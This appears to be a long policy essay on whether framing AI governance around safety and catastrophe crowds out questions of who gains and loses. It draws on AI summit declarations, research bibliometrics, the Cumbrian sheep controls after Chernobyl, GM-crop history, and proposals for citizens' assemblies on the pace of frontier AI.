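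The first full International AI Safety Report (Bengio, 2025) drew on people from many countries but from a narrower range of occupations. Thirty governments, including those of Kenya, Rwanda and the Philippines, nominated members of its advisory panel. Its acknowledgements list 19 civil society reviewers and 14 companies. The civil society reviewers include think tanks, research institutes and the Indigenous-led Australian consultancy Old Ways, New. None is a trade union. Experts can cover job losses without consulting the people who lose their jobs, but the report then contains only data about those people, not their views.

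### What researchers study

Officials get much of their evidence from researchers, so a gap in the literature could reappear in every document that relies on it. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller measure how far the two fields have separated. They searched the papers of twelve conferences from 2020 to 2025 for 216 safety and ethics terms and had a language model check the matches, which left 6,442 papers. They then mapped who had written with whom among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers.

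By this measure, 83.1 percent of collaborations stayed within one field, but 51 percent of the authors in the network used terms from both fields in their work. The 83.1 percent therefore cannot mean that four in five researchers avoid the other field.

Roytburg and Miller also warn that safety and ethics research depend on a few people to connect them. The best-connected 1 percent of authors lie on 58 percent of the shortest paths between a safety author and an ethics author. But when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the "safety" and "ethics" labels at random, the figure was still 52.9 percent. Most of this dependence comes from the shape of the network, in which a few authors write with many others, and it would appear however one divided the field.

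Another of their tests gives clearer evidence of a gap. It found that 16.9 percent of pairs of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher were connected by five or fewer co-authorship links, compared with 21.5 percent when the labels were assigned at random. The separation is real but modest, and we can infer little about its cause from this test, since people tend to write with colleagues who share their training and funding.

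Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, read 383 papers on AI safety and sorted the risks in them into eight types. The most common type was trouble with noisy or unusual data, as when a program misreads a blurred image. The rarest was "undesirable behavior", which included the papers on existential risk. None of the eight types concerns who profits from AI or who loses work to it. Fear of extinction did not crowd out these distributive questions, since most of the papers dealt with ordinary engineering problems.

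Part of that absence comes from the search. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh searched two large databases for papers with words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", then excluded those that did not give a clear need for safe algorithms as a motivation. An economist's study of translators' wages would probably have failed both tests. They finished the search on November 1, 2023, the day the Bletchley summit opened, so it missed everything researchers wrote in response to the summit.

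Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's newer study, *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), corrects some of this. It compared 1,780 safety papers, many of them from company and nonprofit laboratories, with 1,770 papers from the two main ethics conferences. Several subjects appeared almost only in the ethics papers, including the use of algorithms to manage workers, the unequal effects of environmental damage, and conflicts between different people's values. This is the most direct evidence that safety research omits distributive and cultural questions. However, one author classified all the papers from their titles and abstracts alone, so a paper that discussed workers only in its main text would not have been counted as covering them.

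The wording of safety abstracts has become more like that of ethics abstracts over the years. This may be because safety researchers are taking up social questions, or, as Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh point out, it may be because people in both fields are using the same AI tools to polish their prose.

The 2026 study recommends that the two fields work together on shared problems while being open about their remaining disagreements. Some researchers instead divide the work, with one group taking fairness and the other alignment. This avoids open conflict, but questions that belong to both fields can go unstudied, a weakness the Senate's separate forums shared.

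### Headlines and readers

Another possible explanation is that stories about extinction use up the concern people would otherwise have for present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them American. One group read five headlines and short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about present harms such as bias, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the stories would differ only in topic.

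Reading about extinction raised people's rating of AI's capacity to cause it by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It did not consistently reduce their concern about present harms, which people in every group considered more likely than extinction. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference just missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests. The third, larger experiment found no such drop. Hoes and Gilardi had preregistered 69 hypotheses, so we would expect an occasional odd result.

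These experiments are good evidence that frightened readers do not stop caring about bias or jobs, but much weaker evidence about institutions. A reader can rate two dangers nine out of ten without having to choose between them. If an institute with ten researchers moves four of them to biological weapons, it has six left for everything else, even if its director worries about jobs as much as before. The participants also saw a few headlines once, whereas an official may spend years among colleagues who discuss one kind of risk. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also concludes that the experiments leave open what happens to agendas, funding and expertise. To find out, researchers would have to compare budgets and staff before and after an institution adopted the framing.

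Officials who leave out jobs cannot easily blame a lack of public interest. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people to find ones that would mobilize the public. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, they report that concern rises when the message is about nearer harms, such as lost work or damage to mental health.

### Safety, Action, Impact

The international AI summits have changed their name over time, which allows a rough comparison of framings. Britain hosted an "AI Safety Summit" at Bletchley in 2023. After a meeting in Seoul in 2024, France held an "AI Action Summit" in February 2025, and India held an "AI Impact Summit" a year later.

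The summits' agendas changed along with their names. The French hosts largely used "action" to mean the adoption of AI, as CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* explains, but their official themes also included the future of work and "innovation and culture". In Delhi, speakers emphasized affordable computing and training. CEPA, a Washington think tank, found that the Delhi declaration never uses the words "risk" or "safety". A draft, the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), opens with the principle "Welfare for all, Happiness of all" and says that the benefits of AI should be "shared by humanity".

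Attendance at the summits also grew, from 100 at Bletchley to more than 1,000 in Paris and 600,000 in Delhi, according to Brookings. Delhi also had a public exhibition, so its figure is a poor guide to who had influence. The number of governments endorsing each declaration is more informative. Twenty-eight signed the Bletchley Declaration, while 89 countries and the EU endorsed the one from Delhi, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026). The Indian website Vikaspedia gives a later total of 91 countries and organizations.

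Safety commitments became vaguer between the Seoul and Delhi summits. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) records that sixteen AI developers promised at Seoul to test their models for dangerous behavior, protect the weights from theft and publish plans for severe risks before the Paris summit. Those promises were voluntary, but they came from named companies and had a deadline. The Delhi summit produced voluntary guidance and investment pledges, which Nolan (2026), in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, puts at $200 billion. Its promise to share the benefits of AI is as vague as the Asilomar principle of 2017.

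Supporters of a narrower agenda had expected a broad one to cause problems. Before the Paris summit, GovAI's *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit* argued that the summit series needed a clear scope to complement other initiatives rather than compete with them. Transformer's *India's AI summit is trying to do too much* predicted that the Delhi summit's lack of focus would make concrete results unlikely. Paul Berg had defended the 1975 Asilomar meeting on similar grounds.

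The broader agenda did not give critics much more power either. Global Network Initiative's *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* credits India with bringing the needs of poorer countries into the official program, but says that civil society groups from those countries still faced extra barriers to taking part.

The new names probably did not cause these changes. The host was different each time, and American voters had elected Donald Trump between the Seoul and Paris meetings. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* attributes the shift in Paris to a rapid change in political priorities. Hosts who wanted a different agenda would naturally have picked a different name. Even so, the comparison counts against the simplest version of the critics' claim, because when governments talked less about safety, poorer countries' access to AI moved up the agenda but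 people who might lose their work to AI gained no power over the outcome.

### Distribution restated as catastrophe

Some safety researchers do study who holds power. The safety papers in Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's 2026 study include work on AI-assisted coups and on harms that build up gradually across society. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control of their future without any AI rebelling. Governments and companies now have to treat people tolerably well because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers, but they will need people less if AI does most of that work.

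This research brings ownership into the field, but it changes the question from whether ownership is fair to whether it could lead to a catastrophe. Suppose a few companies now earn most of the money that translators used to earn. A legislature concerned with fairness could tax the companies and compensate the translators. An analyst concerned with catastrophe would instead have to estimate how likely the companies' power is to escape democratic control, and she might recommend limits on who can give orders to the strongest models. The translators would still be poor even if those limits removed the danger.

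Okezue Bell, president of the nonprofit Fidutam, made a similar argument at the Senate's doomsday forum, saying that discrimination and disinformation might "snowball" into existential risks. This argument may win attention from people who study catastrophes, who have money and access to the models. But it treats discrimination as important because it could lead to something worse, so anyone who doubts that it will can dismiss concerns about discrimination. Opponents of genetically modified crops took the same risk when they relied on claims about health.

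### Ballots and contracts

People have also raised distributive objections to AI in venues where they don't have to show that it is dangerous, just as California did not have to show that reactors were. On November 3, 2026, Americans in 10 states voted on local measures about data centers, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) cites CNBC's count of 41 measures. Voters sided against the industry almost everywhere. Its only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026). Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

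These voters had a power that the residents around Three Mile Island lacked, so the safety framing has not shut distributive questions out of politics. But the measures covered only the data centers themselves. A town that refuses a data center gets no share of the profits from a model that a company trains elsewhere, and the company may build in the next county. Workers whose jobs AI may affect, such as translators, had nothing to vote on if no data center was planned in their town.

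After a strike in 2023, the film actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, won a contract that gives members substantial control over digital copies of themselves, as Miller notes. The studios needed the actors back at work, but most translators are freelancers and cannot put the same pressure on their customers.

### Cultural questions

There is much less evidence on culture. Researchers have counted papers on bias and catastrophe, but nobody seems to have made a comparable count of objections about ways of life.

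In October 2023 the filmmaker Justine Bateman pointed out that only one of the first 43 guests at the Senate forums was an artist, the president of the Writers Guild. A musician and several film and news union officials came to a later forum, but much of it was about copyright, so people who worried about what would happen to music once machines could compose it had to discuss who owned the recordings. Nobody at the eight forums after the first represented a religious body. They were as absent from the innovation and workforce forums as from the one on doomsday, so the safety framing is unlikely to be the main reason for their absence.

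At the workforce forum, Bonnie Castillo, a registered nurse who led a nurses' union, said hospitals were using AI to "outsource, devalue, deskill, and automate" nursing. Her objection is partly about pay, but also about what it means to be a nurse and whether a nurse's judgment should count. She also said the practice put patients at risk, which is the part of her objection a safety regulator could act on.

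In the hearings that Leach studied, values came up largely as a matter of rivalry between countries. Senator Chris Coons worried that Chinese AI would reinforce the values of the Communist Party, and wanted AI that strengthened "open markets, open societies, and democracy". This assumes that Americans share one set of values, but they also disagree with each other, for example about whether children should learn to write without a chatbot, and that disagreement is not about China.

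Safety researchers do collect people's preferences to train models. This can change how a chatbot answers a schoolchild, but it cannot settle whether the school should use one. Kulveit and colleagues go further and consider what might happen if AI produced most of a society's stories, music and conversation. They treat this as another way for people to lose control, so they still frame the cultural question as a catastrophic risk.

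Governments may avoid cultural questions for a reason unrelated to safety. Officials in a liberal democracy are often reluctant to say that one way of life is better than another, and courts may stop them if they try. This reluctance has limits. Mexico, for example, protected native corn in its constitution, and Norway's gene technology law includes a test of whether a product is ethically justifiable.

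## Does the exclusion matter?

A safety process can leave questions out without doing any harm. For example, a fire inspector ignores the prices in a hospital's cafeteria, which probably makes the patients safer. Critics of narrow safety rules therefore have to show what harm the exclusion does. One argument is that it shuts out people whose knowledge safety depends on. Another is that people who have to live with a decision deserve a say in what the decision covers. Critics also argue that ignored questions have to be answered later, when answering them is more expensive.

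### The Cumbrian sheep farmers

A famous example of the argument about knowledge comes from the hills near Windscale, which was called Sellafield by the 1980s. In May 1986, thunderstorms washed radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident onto upland pastures in Britain. Scientists and politicians called the effects negligible, but on June 20 the government suddenly banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in several areas, including part of Cumbria. Scientists expected the contamination to fall within about three weeks. Hill farmers could put up with a ban that short because they had few lambs ready to sell before late August. But after three weeks, the government extended the ban indefinitely.

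Brian Wynne, the sociologist who had analyzed the Windscale inquiry, interviewed the farmers at length. His *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992) traced the forecast to studies of alkaline clay, which binds caesium so that plants cannot absorb it. Lambs on such land would eat contaminated grass only once. The Cumbrian hills have acid peat, where roots can still take up caesium, so it kept returning to the grass and then to the lambs.

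The original restrictions covered 9,800 farms and more than 4 million sheep across the United Kingdom, according to Wearne's 2012 paper for the Food Standards Agency, *The Removal of Post-Chernobyl Sheep Controls*. The last controls, on eight farms in Cumbria and 327 in Wales, ended in 2012, according to the BBC's *Post-Chernobyl disaster sheep controls lifted on last UK farms*. Scientists had expected the restrictions to last three weeks, but they lasted 26 years.

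The farmers knew how hill farms worked, though they knew no more than the scientists about caesium in peat. Scientists advised them to keep their lambs longer on the cleaner grass in the valleys. The farmers pointed out that valley grass was so scarce that the extra animals would strip it within days and ruin the next year's breeding. Some who followed the advice to wait lost their compensation because they missed the deadline for selling their lambs.

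Scientists also tested whether bentonite, a mineral that binds caesium, would reduce the contamination. They spread different amounts on fenced plots and measured the caesium in the sheep on each. Farmers warned that hill sheep, which normally roam over open land, would lose condition behind fences and spoil the results. The scientists went ahead, then quietly abandoned the trial for the reason the farmers had given.

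Many farmers also suspected that some of the caesium had come from Sellafield. Scientists said it had not, citing the ratio of the two main forms of caesium, which can indicate its source. Fallout from Chernobyl had about two parts of caesium-137 to one part of caesium-134. Caesium-134 decays much faster, so old deposits have almost none left. If a sample contains four parts of caesium-137 to one of caesium-134, Chernobyl can account for only two of the four parts, and the other two must be older. It later emerged that only about half of the caesium had come from Chernobyl. The rest came from sources including nuclear weapons tests and the 1957 Windscale fire at Sellafield, so the farmers had been partly right.

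Wynne concluded that the farmers judged the scientists sensibly, by whether their predictions were right, whether they admitted mistakes and whom they worked for. He also thought the scientists had threatened the farmers' identity as specialists. *Woolly thinking in the field*, a review in Times Higher Education, doubted that the identity claim added much. The practical lesson does not depend on that claim, because the advice about valley grass was bad whether or not it threatened the farmers' identity.

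The case is limited evidence for including the public. The most damaging mistake was about soil chemistry, and the farmers could not have corrected it. Some ecologists told Wynne that they had known about the problem and warned the government, but that its advisers thought too much like physicists to listen. Inviting more kinds of scientist might have helped more than inviting farmers. Wynne also did not count how often the farmers were wrong, so we cannot tell from his study how far officials should rely on knowledge like theirs.

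In April 2002, the sociologists of science Collins and Evans argued against trying to fix scientific advice simply by giving ordinary citizens more rights over it. They thought the Cumbrian farmers deserved a hearing because they had expert knowledge of sheep, even without formal qualifications. A London bus driver had the same right to vote on food policy but lacked that expertise.

This is a good reply to the argument about knowledge, because an agency can consult such experts and still consider only safety. But the Cumbrian case also shows why an agency may need to understand who gains and who pays. The government let farmers sell contaminated sheep if they marked them with paint and nobody slaughtered them until they were clean. The price of marked sheep collapsed, and lowland farmers bought many of them, waited for the caesium to leave the animals' bodies and sold them at a large profit.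 The scheme protected people who ate lamb, but hill farmers bore much of the cost. Many hill farmers kept their sheep rather than sell them, which an official could have predicted by asking what a marked lamb would sell for.

### A say in the question

The argument about legitimacy would apply even if the farmers had known nothing useful. It starts from the idea that people should have some influence over decisions that bind them. Because the choice of question partly determines the answer, they should have some influence over that choice too.

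Jasanoff (2003), in *Technologies of Humility*, developed this into a program for reform. She called risk assessment, cost-benefit analysis and similar methods of prediction "technologies of hubris". They are useful, but they draw attention to what experts can calculate and make the rest look irrelevant. Toxicologists, for example, had refined their tests of single chemicals, although people are normally exposed to many chemicals at once. She wanted governments to add "technologies of humility", by which she meant habits and procedures for dealing with what nobody can predict or control. These would examine four subjects:

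- framing, or what the purpose of a technology is and whether officials have defined the problem well
- vulnerability, or who could get hurt and how their history, location and social ties affect this
- distribution, or who benefits
- learning, or how a society can draw lessons from events that people interpret differently

In Cumbria, officials asked whether the lamb was safe to eat, while farmers also asked how their farms would survive. A hill farm with little valley grass was more vulnerable than a lowland farm with the same amount of caesium. The marking scheme helped lowland buyers but hurt hill farmers. When the forecast failed, scientists called it an innocent mistake, but many farmers suspected a conspiracy.

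Jasanoff acknowledged that public participation often disappoints. People may lack the time, money or knowledge to take part, or may get the chance only after the main choices have been made. Openness can also worsen a conflict, because each side uses the new information to attack the other. She described her four subjects as pebbles thrown into a pond, "with untested force".

A defender of expert agencies can answer that people already have a say through elections and can reasonably leave some questions to specialists. Airline passengers do not need to help define metal fatigue, since they all want the plane to be safe. The legitimacy argument is much stronger when people disagree about the purpose itself, as the waste plant's neighbors disagreed with its owners. An August 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, overstates the principle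 when it says that decisions binding everyone need "everyone in the room". A frontier model affects too many people for all of them to take part, so the real dispute is over who can represent them.

In the United States, the people making decisions about AI also seem to disagree with the public about safety itself. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) cites polls in which 57 percent of Americans wanted immediate federal regulation of AI and 63 percent wanted a pause in AI development and data center construction while the country put safeguards in place. In another poll, 86 percent supported independent safety standards even if they slowed AI down. Poll answers depend on the wording, but these suggest that a public with more influence might ask for stricter safety rules before it asked for a share of the profits.

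### Do excluded questions come back?

*CRISPR Democracy*, an essay by Jasanoff and her co-authors in Issues in Science and Technology, also makes the argument about delay. It presents the long fight over genetically modified crops as the world reopening everything that the 1975 Asilomar meeting had excluded. By then companies had invested heavily and protesters were destroying test plots. On this view, an earlier discussion would have led to smaller losses.

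The history fits this account but does not prove it. The same meeting preceded the introduction of GM crops in the United States, where resistance was much weaker, so the exclusion alone cannot explain Europe's stronger resistance. Mad cow disease and different habits of shopping and farming probably also mattered. We also do not know what an earlier discussion would have achieved. Norway, whose officials must consider social benefit, avoided some disputes by keeping GM crops out, but its farmers gave up any benefit from them.

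Some excluded questions return without causing much disruption. When the Human Genome Project began, its first director, James Watson, set aside part of the budget to study the ethical, legal and social effects of genetics. He admitted that he did so partly in self-defense, fearing that people would otherwise take him for a secret eugenicist. The research went ahead. In 1998 a small cotton-seed company patented a way to make crops produce sterile seed, which would have stopped farmers from saving it. Rumors spread that Monsanto would acquire the technique. A campaign group named it the "Terminator" and forced Monsanto to back down while the product was still years from the market. The question of who controls seed had returned before farmers depended on the technique.

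The Cumbrian interviews provide better evidence, because the farmers themselves linked an old exclusion to their later distrust. When Wynne asked farmers why they did not believe Sellafield was innocent, many talked about the 1957 fire. Farmers had poured away contaminated milk for weeks afterward, and the authorities had kept much about the accident secret. The farmers hardly protested at the time. They also stayed out of the 1977 inquiry into the site's expansion, partly because friends and relatives worked there. Officials could easily have mistaken their silence for trust. Thirty years after the fire, scientists needed the farmers to believe them and found that many did not.

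Scientists also seem to have missed the chance the fire gave them to study how caesium behaves on the hills, which could have prevented the mistake of 1986. But the government had concealed facts about safety in 1957, which is different from refusing to discuss ownership or ways of life. The case is good evidence that secrecy causes harm years later, but weaker evidence that a narrow but honest safety process does.

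### In defense of narrow mandates

An agency with one task can become good at it, and outsiders can tell when it fails. The Food Standards Agency's decision to end the sheep controls is an example. Wearne's paper estimated the radiation dose people would receive from eating unusually large amounts of lamb from the most contaminated flocks. The average dose was less than 0.09 millisieverts a year, against a reference level of 1. The monitoring and the payments to farmers cost about £655,000 a year for 335 farms and had almost no effect on anyone's dose.

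Some Welsh farmers wanted to keep the controls. They accepted that the meat was safe, but worried that shoppers would not understand this and would stop buying Welsh lamb. The agency recorded their concern, planned a campaign to reassure consumers and recommended lifting the controls anyway. If it had also been required to protect the reputation of Welsh lamb, it might have gone on paying for tests that protected nobody's health. Its decision would also have been harder to check, because an agency with several aims can excuse failure at one by pointing to another.

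Narrow mandates work less well when nobody is responsible for the problems they leave out. Before the Bletchley summit, the British government said that other bodies could handle bias better. Almost three years later, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found the law on AI "patchy and confused". Many regulators covered some of the harm, but no single body coordinated them, and people whose cases fell outside every regulator's remit could be left without redress. The committee's examples included software that profiled prisoners in ways that disproportionately affected ethnic minorities, and software that flagged workers for discipline without good reason. It said the government had taken important steps against some risks, especially those to national security.

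### The appeal to legislatures

Defenders of agencies with narrow mandates often reply that legislatures should decide how gains are distributed, because voters can remove politicians who divide them badly but cannot remove a toxicologist. The Supreme Court relied on the same idea in 1983 when it told residents around Three Mile Island to use the political process. Legislatures are the right bodies to decide, but leaving the decision to them helps people only if they act.

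On AI, the record up to December 2026 is poor. Congress had not passed a general law on who should share the gains from AI or compensate the workers it displaces. Austin describes how companies and a few officials acted instead. In late September the heads of the leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary promise to regulate themselves. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were also setting up a Standards Authority for Frontier AI to coordinate testing and incident reports. They modeled it on the American stockbrokers' self-regulatory body, which a federal agency supervises, but nobody in government supervises the new one.

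The Office of Technology Assessment advised Congress on new technology, and its work arguably included social and economic effects. Congress closed it in 1995. European politicians briefly debated a "fourth hurdle" for biotechnology, which would have added social and economic effects to the usual tests of safety, quality and effectiveness. They dropped the idea, although a 2015 opt-out let governments cite such effects when restricting the growing of GM crops.

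This record weakens the defense of narrow agencies, but it doesn't show that the safety framing caused the inaction. Congress had not passed a general law on catastrophic AI risk either. A divided legislature under pressure from a rich industry may fail to act on any subject, regardless of framing.

### Agreement among rivals

A short agenda can help people work together when they disagree about almost everything else. In 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to "pace the frontier", or control how fast AI becomes more capable. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published a week later, notes that there are many reasons to do this but concentrates on existential risk. A socialist and a venture capitalist could both support its aim without agreeing on who should own the companies.

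In *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, Kasirzadeh (2025) argues that a broader safety agenda would attract more allies. People may never agree on the probability of extinction, she writes, but they can agree that driverless cars should obey speed limits. Software security experts and ethicists would also join more readily if the agenda recognized their work. She is probably right about building a coalition at home, but her longer list still consists of safety problems, so it does not show that rivals could agree as easily about taxes or ownership. Agreement doesn't guarantee much either, since the rival companies that signed the White House accord agreed on a promise that nobody can enforce.

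### If a catastrophe is near

According to the argument from urgency, people can argue about wages or ownership later only if civilization survives. If AI might soon cause an irreversible catastrophe, preventing it protects every later choice about distribution, including those critics care about.

How much this justifies depends on whether a broader discussion delays safeguards. Suppose that each month without them carries a 0.5 percent chance of catastrophe, and that adding jobs and ownership to the negotiations takes six more months. The delay then adds a risk of

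$$1 - (1 - 0.005)^6 \approx 0.03$$

or about 3 percent, which would be a terrible price for a fairer meeting. But if a second group of officials discusses jobs and ownership at the same time, the delay may be close to zero and the argument no longer applies. Urgency is therefore a reason to put safety first when both subjects need the same staff or the same vote. It is not a reason to have nobody working on distribution.

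Forecasts from 2025 and 2026 make this a practical problem. *AI 2027*, an essay published in April 2025, describes a race to superintelligence that lasts until late 2027, with a real chance that people lose control. In July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 17 Nobel laureates, warned in a statement that AI might become radically more powerful within a decade. If the earlier date is right, legislatures probably won't settle who owns AI in time, and officials should spend the next few months preventing a disaster. If people have ten years, they have time to settle ownership as well.

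If the short forecasts are right, questions about distribution will also arise sooner. The July statement lists mass job losses among the risks. If AI replaces most workers before anyone has agreed how to divide the gains, those workers may lose the bargaining power that Kulveit and colleagues described. Even if a catastrophe were prevented, the owners of AI would still have a say in how the gains are divided, but everyone else might not. Someone who believes the shortest forecasts should therefore want separate work on distribution to begin immediately.

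### Four remedies

The resident who objected to the waste plant's profits would gain something different from each of the main proposals.

| Remedy | What the resident gains | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Separate bodies for safety and distribution | A forum that can rule on the profits | Two proceedings, with gaps between them |
| Expert analysis combined with public deliberation | Some influence over what the experts study | Repeated meetings before a decision |
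| Public seats on an expert committee | Early information and perhaps a vote | Specialists can usually outvote her |
| A citizens' assembly | A small chance of selection, then time and expert help | Organizers choose the question, and officials may ignore the answer |

Separate bodies protect someone who has been excluded only if both have real power, as the state utility commissions and the federal nuclear agency did. The Office of Technology Assessment could only give advice, and Congress easily abolished it.

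*Understanding Risk* (1996), a report by the US National Research Council, proposed combining analysis with deliberation. People with a stake in a decision would help define the problem before the analysts started, and would return to it as results came in. At the waste plant, officials would first ask residents, the company and the city what they needed to know. A farmer might point out that families eat vegetables grown under the smoke, so the toxicologist would study food as well as air. After seeing the results, residents might ask for a comparison with a smaller plant, which the analysts would then make, though the agency would still make the decision.

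This would have suited Cumbria, where farmers could have explained the problem with fences before the bentonite trial. But it takes time, and a determined company or residents' group could prolong it by asking for further studies. It also cannot give an agency powers the law withholds. If the statute covers only emissions, the residents can improve the assessment but cannot claim a share of the profits. In 2003 Jasanoff wrote that few governments had adopted any systematic way to revise their first definition of a problem.

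Adding public seats to an expert committee is cheaper and faster than convening a board of residents, but the public seats on the federal committee for recombinant DNA may have changed nothing. The Cambridge review board, where residents held every seat, had real influence, though only over public health.

### Citizens' assemblies on AI

Organizers of a citizens' assembly choose members by lot, usually so that they match the population in age, sex and similar characteristics. The members hear from experts, discuss the subject in small groups and make recommendations. *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023) proposed using such assemblies for AI. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, with Audrey Tang, September 2026) called for a global assembly, independent of AI companies and national governments, on how fast frontier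 AI should advance.

Hélène Landemore, a political theorist, compares the AI race to a "stag hunt". Hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to catch a hare alone. Suppose a country gets 4 points if it and its rival both slow down, 3 if it races, and 0 if it slows down alone. If *q* is the probability that the rival slows down, slowing down is worth 4*q* on average. The country should do so only if

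$$4q > 3, \quad \text{or} \quad q > 0.75$$

So both countries may race even though both would prefer to slow down, because neither is at least 75 percent sure that the other will slow down too. According to Landemore, they need a way to verify each other's actions and a witness they both trust. Evaluators hired by AI companies, who judge models by the companies' own thresholds, cannot reassure a rival government, but a representative assembly might be more credible.

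Her argument depends on a country getting 3 points for racing while its rival slows down. If it would get 5, it does better by racing whatever the rival does, and trust no longer solves the problem. The US government may see the race this way. Austin quotes a Federal Trade Commission official who said, "We need to win this SI race absolutely, and we are winning." An assembly would also depend on evaluators to tell it what the companies were doing, and it could not make Washington or Beijing obey.

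*How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, which Landemore had published a month earlier, proposes a plan for very short timelines. AI companies would first use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what they want from AI, and draft a statement of principles within months. People would then revise the draft in online discussions. If time allowed, local and national assemblies would follow, and finally a global one. Landemore acknowledges that chatbot users do not represent humanity, that the models may distort what people say, and that the companies would control the first stage. No court could enforce the result. The plan's advantage is that it would produce at least a draft even if the later stages came too late.

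Companies have already tried limited forms of public consultation. Meta brought together nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries in 2022 to discuss harassment in virtual reality, and later held two forums on generative AI with more than 1,000 people each. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, collected principles for a chatbot from about 1,000 Americans. A test model trained on those principles was less biased in some areas than Anthropic's standard model. But the consultation gave the public no right to help write later rules, and a small internal team, advised by a few outside experts, wrote the new constitution that Anthropic published for its models in January 2026.

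In 2024, Taiwan's government held an assembly on scam advertisements that used AI to imitate real people. Audrey Tang, then the digital minister, recalls that officials sent text messages to 200,000 random numbers and chose 447 people to match the population. They met in groups of ten, and each had to persuade the others in the group before an idea could go forward. That July, the legislature passed a fraud law that required online platforms to verify their advertisers. The assembly may have helped, but the scams were so common that legislators had good reason to act anyway. The matching may also have missed differences between the 447 members and other Taiwanese, since people who answer a government text probably care more about politics than those who ignore it.

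Tang also points out that selection by lot saves time but leaves most people uninvited. In Tang's example, choosing 10,000 people from the whole world would give each person about a 1 in 800,000 chance. The Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign to bring public deliberation into the United Nations' talks on AI, therefore wants community assemblies as well as a global one. Canada's assemblies on online expression produced detailed proposals, including a digital regulator, an ombudsperson and more openness about algorithmic decisions. But *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, includes warnings from other countries that online participation can keep people busy without giving them influence.

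In May 2026, California opened an online discussion of AI to every resident, so the participants were self-selected. *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026) lists the three themes with the most support: holding AI companies responsible for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for where and how people can use AI safely. The demand for resources is partly a distributive question, because data centers can raise their neighbors' electricity bills. The other two themes would fit easily on a safety regulator's agenda.
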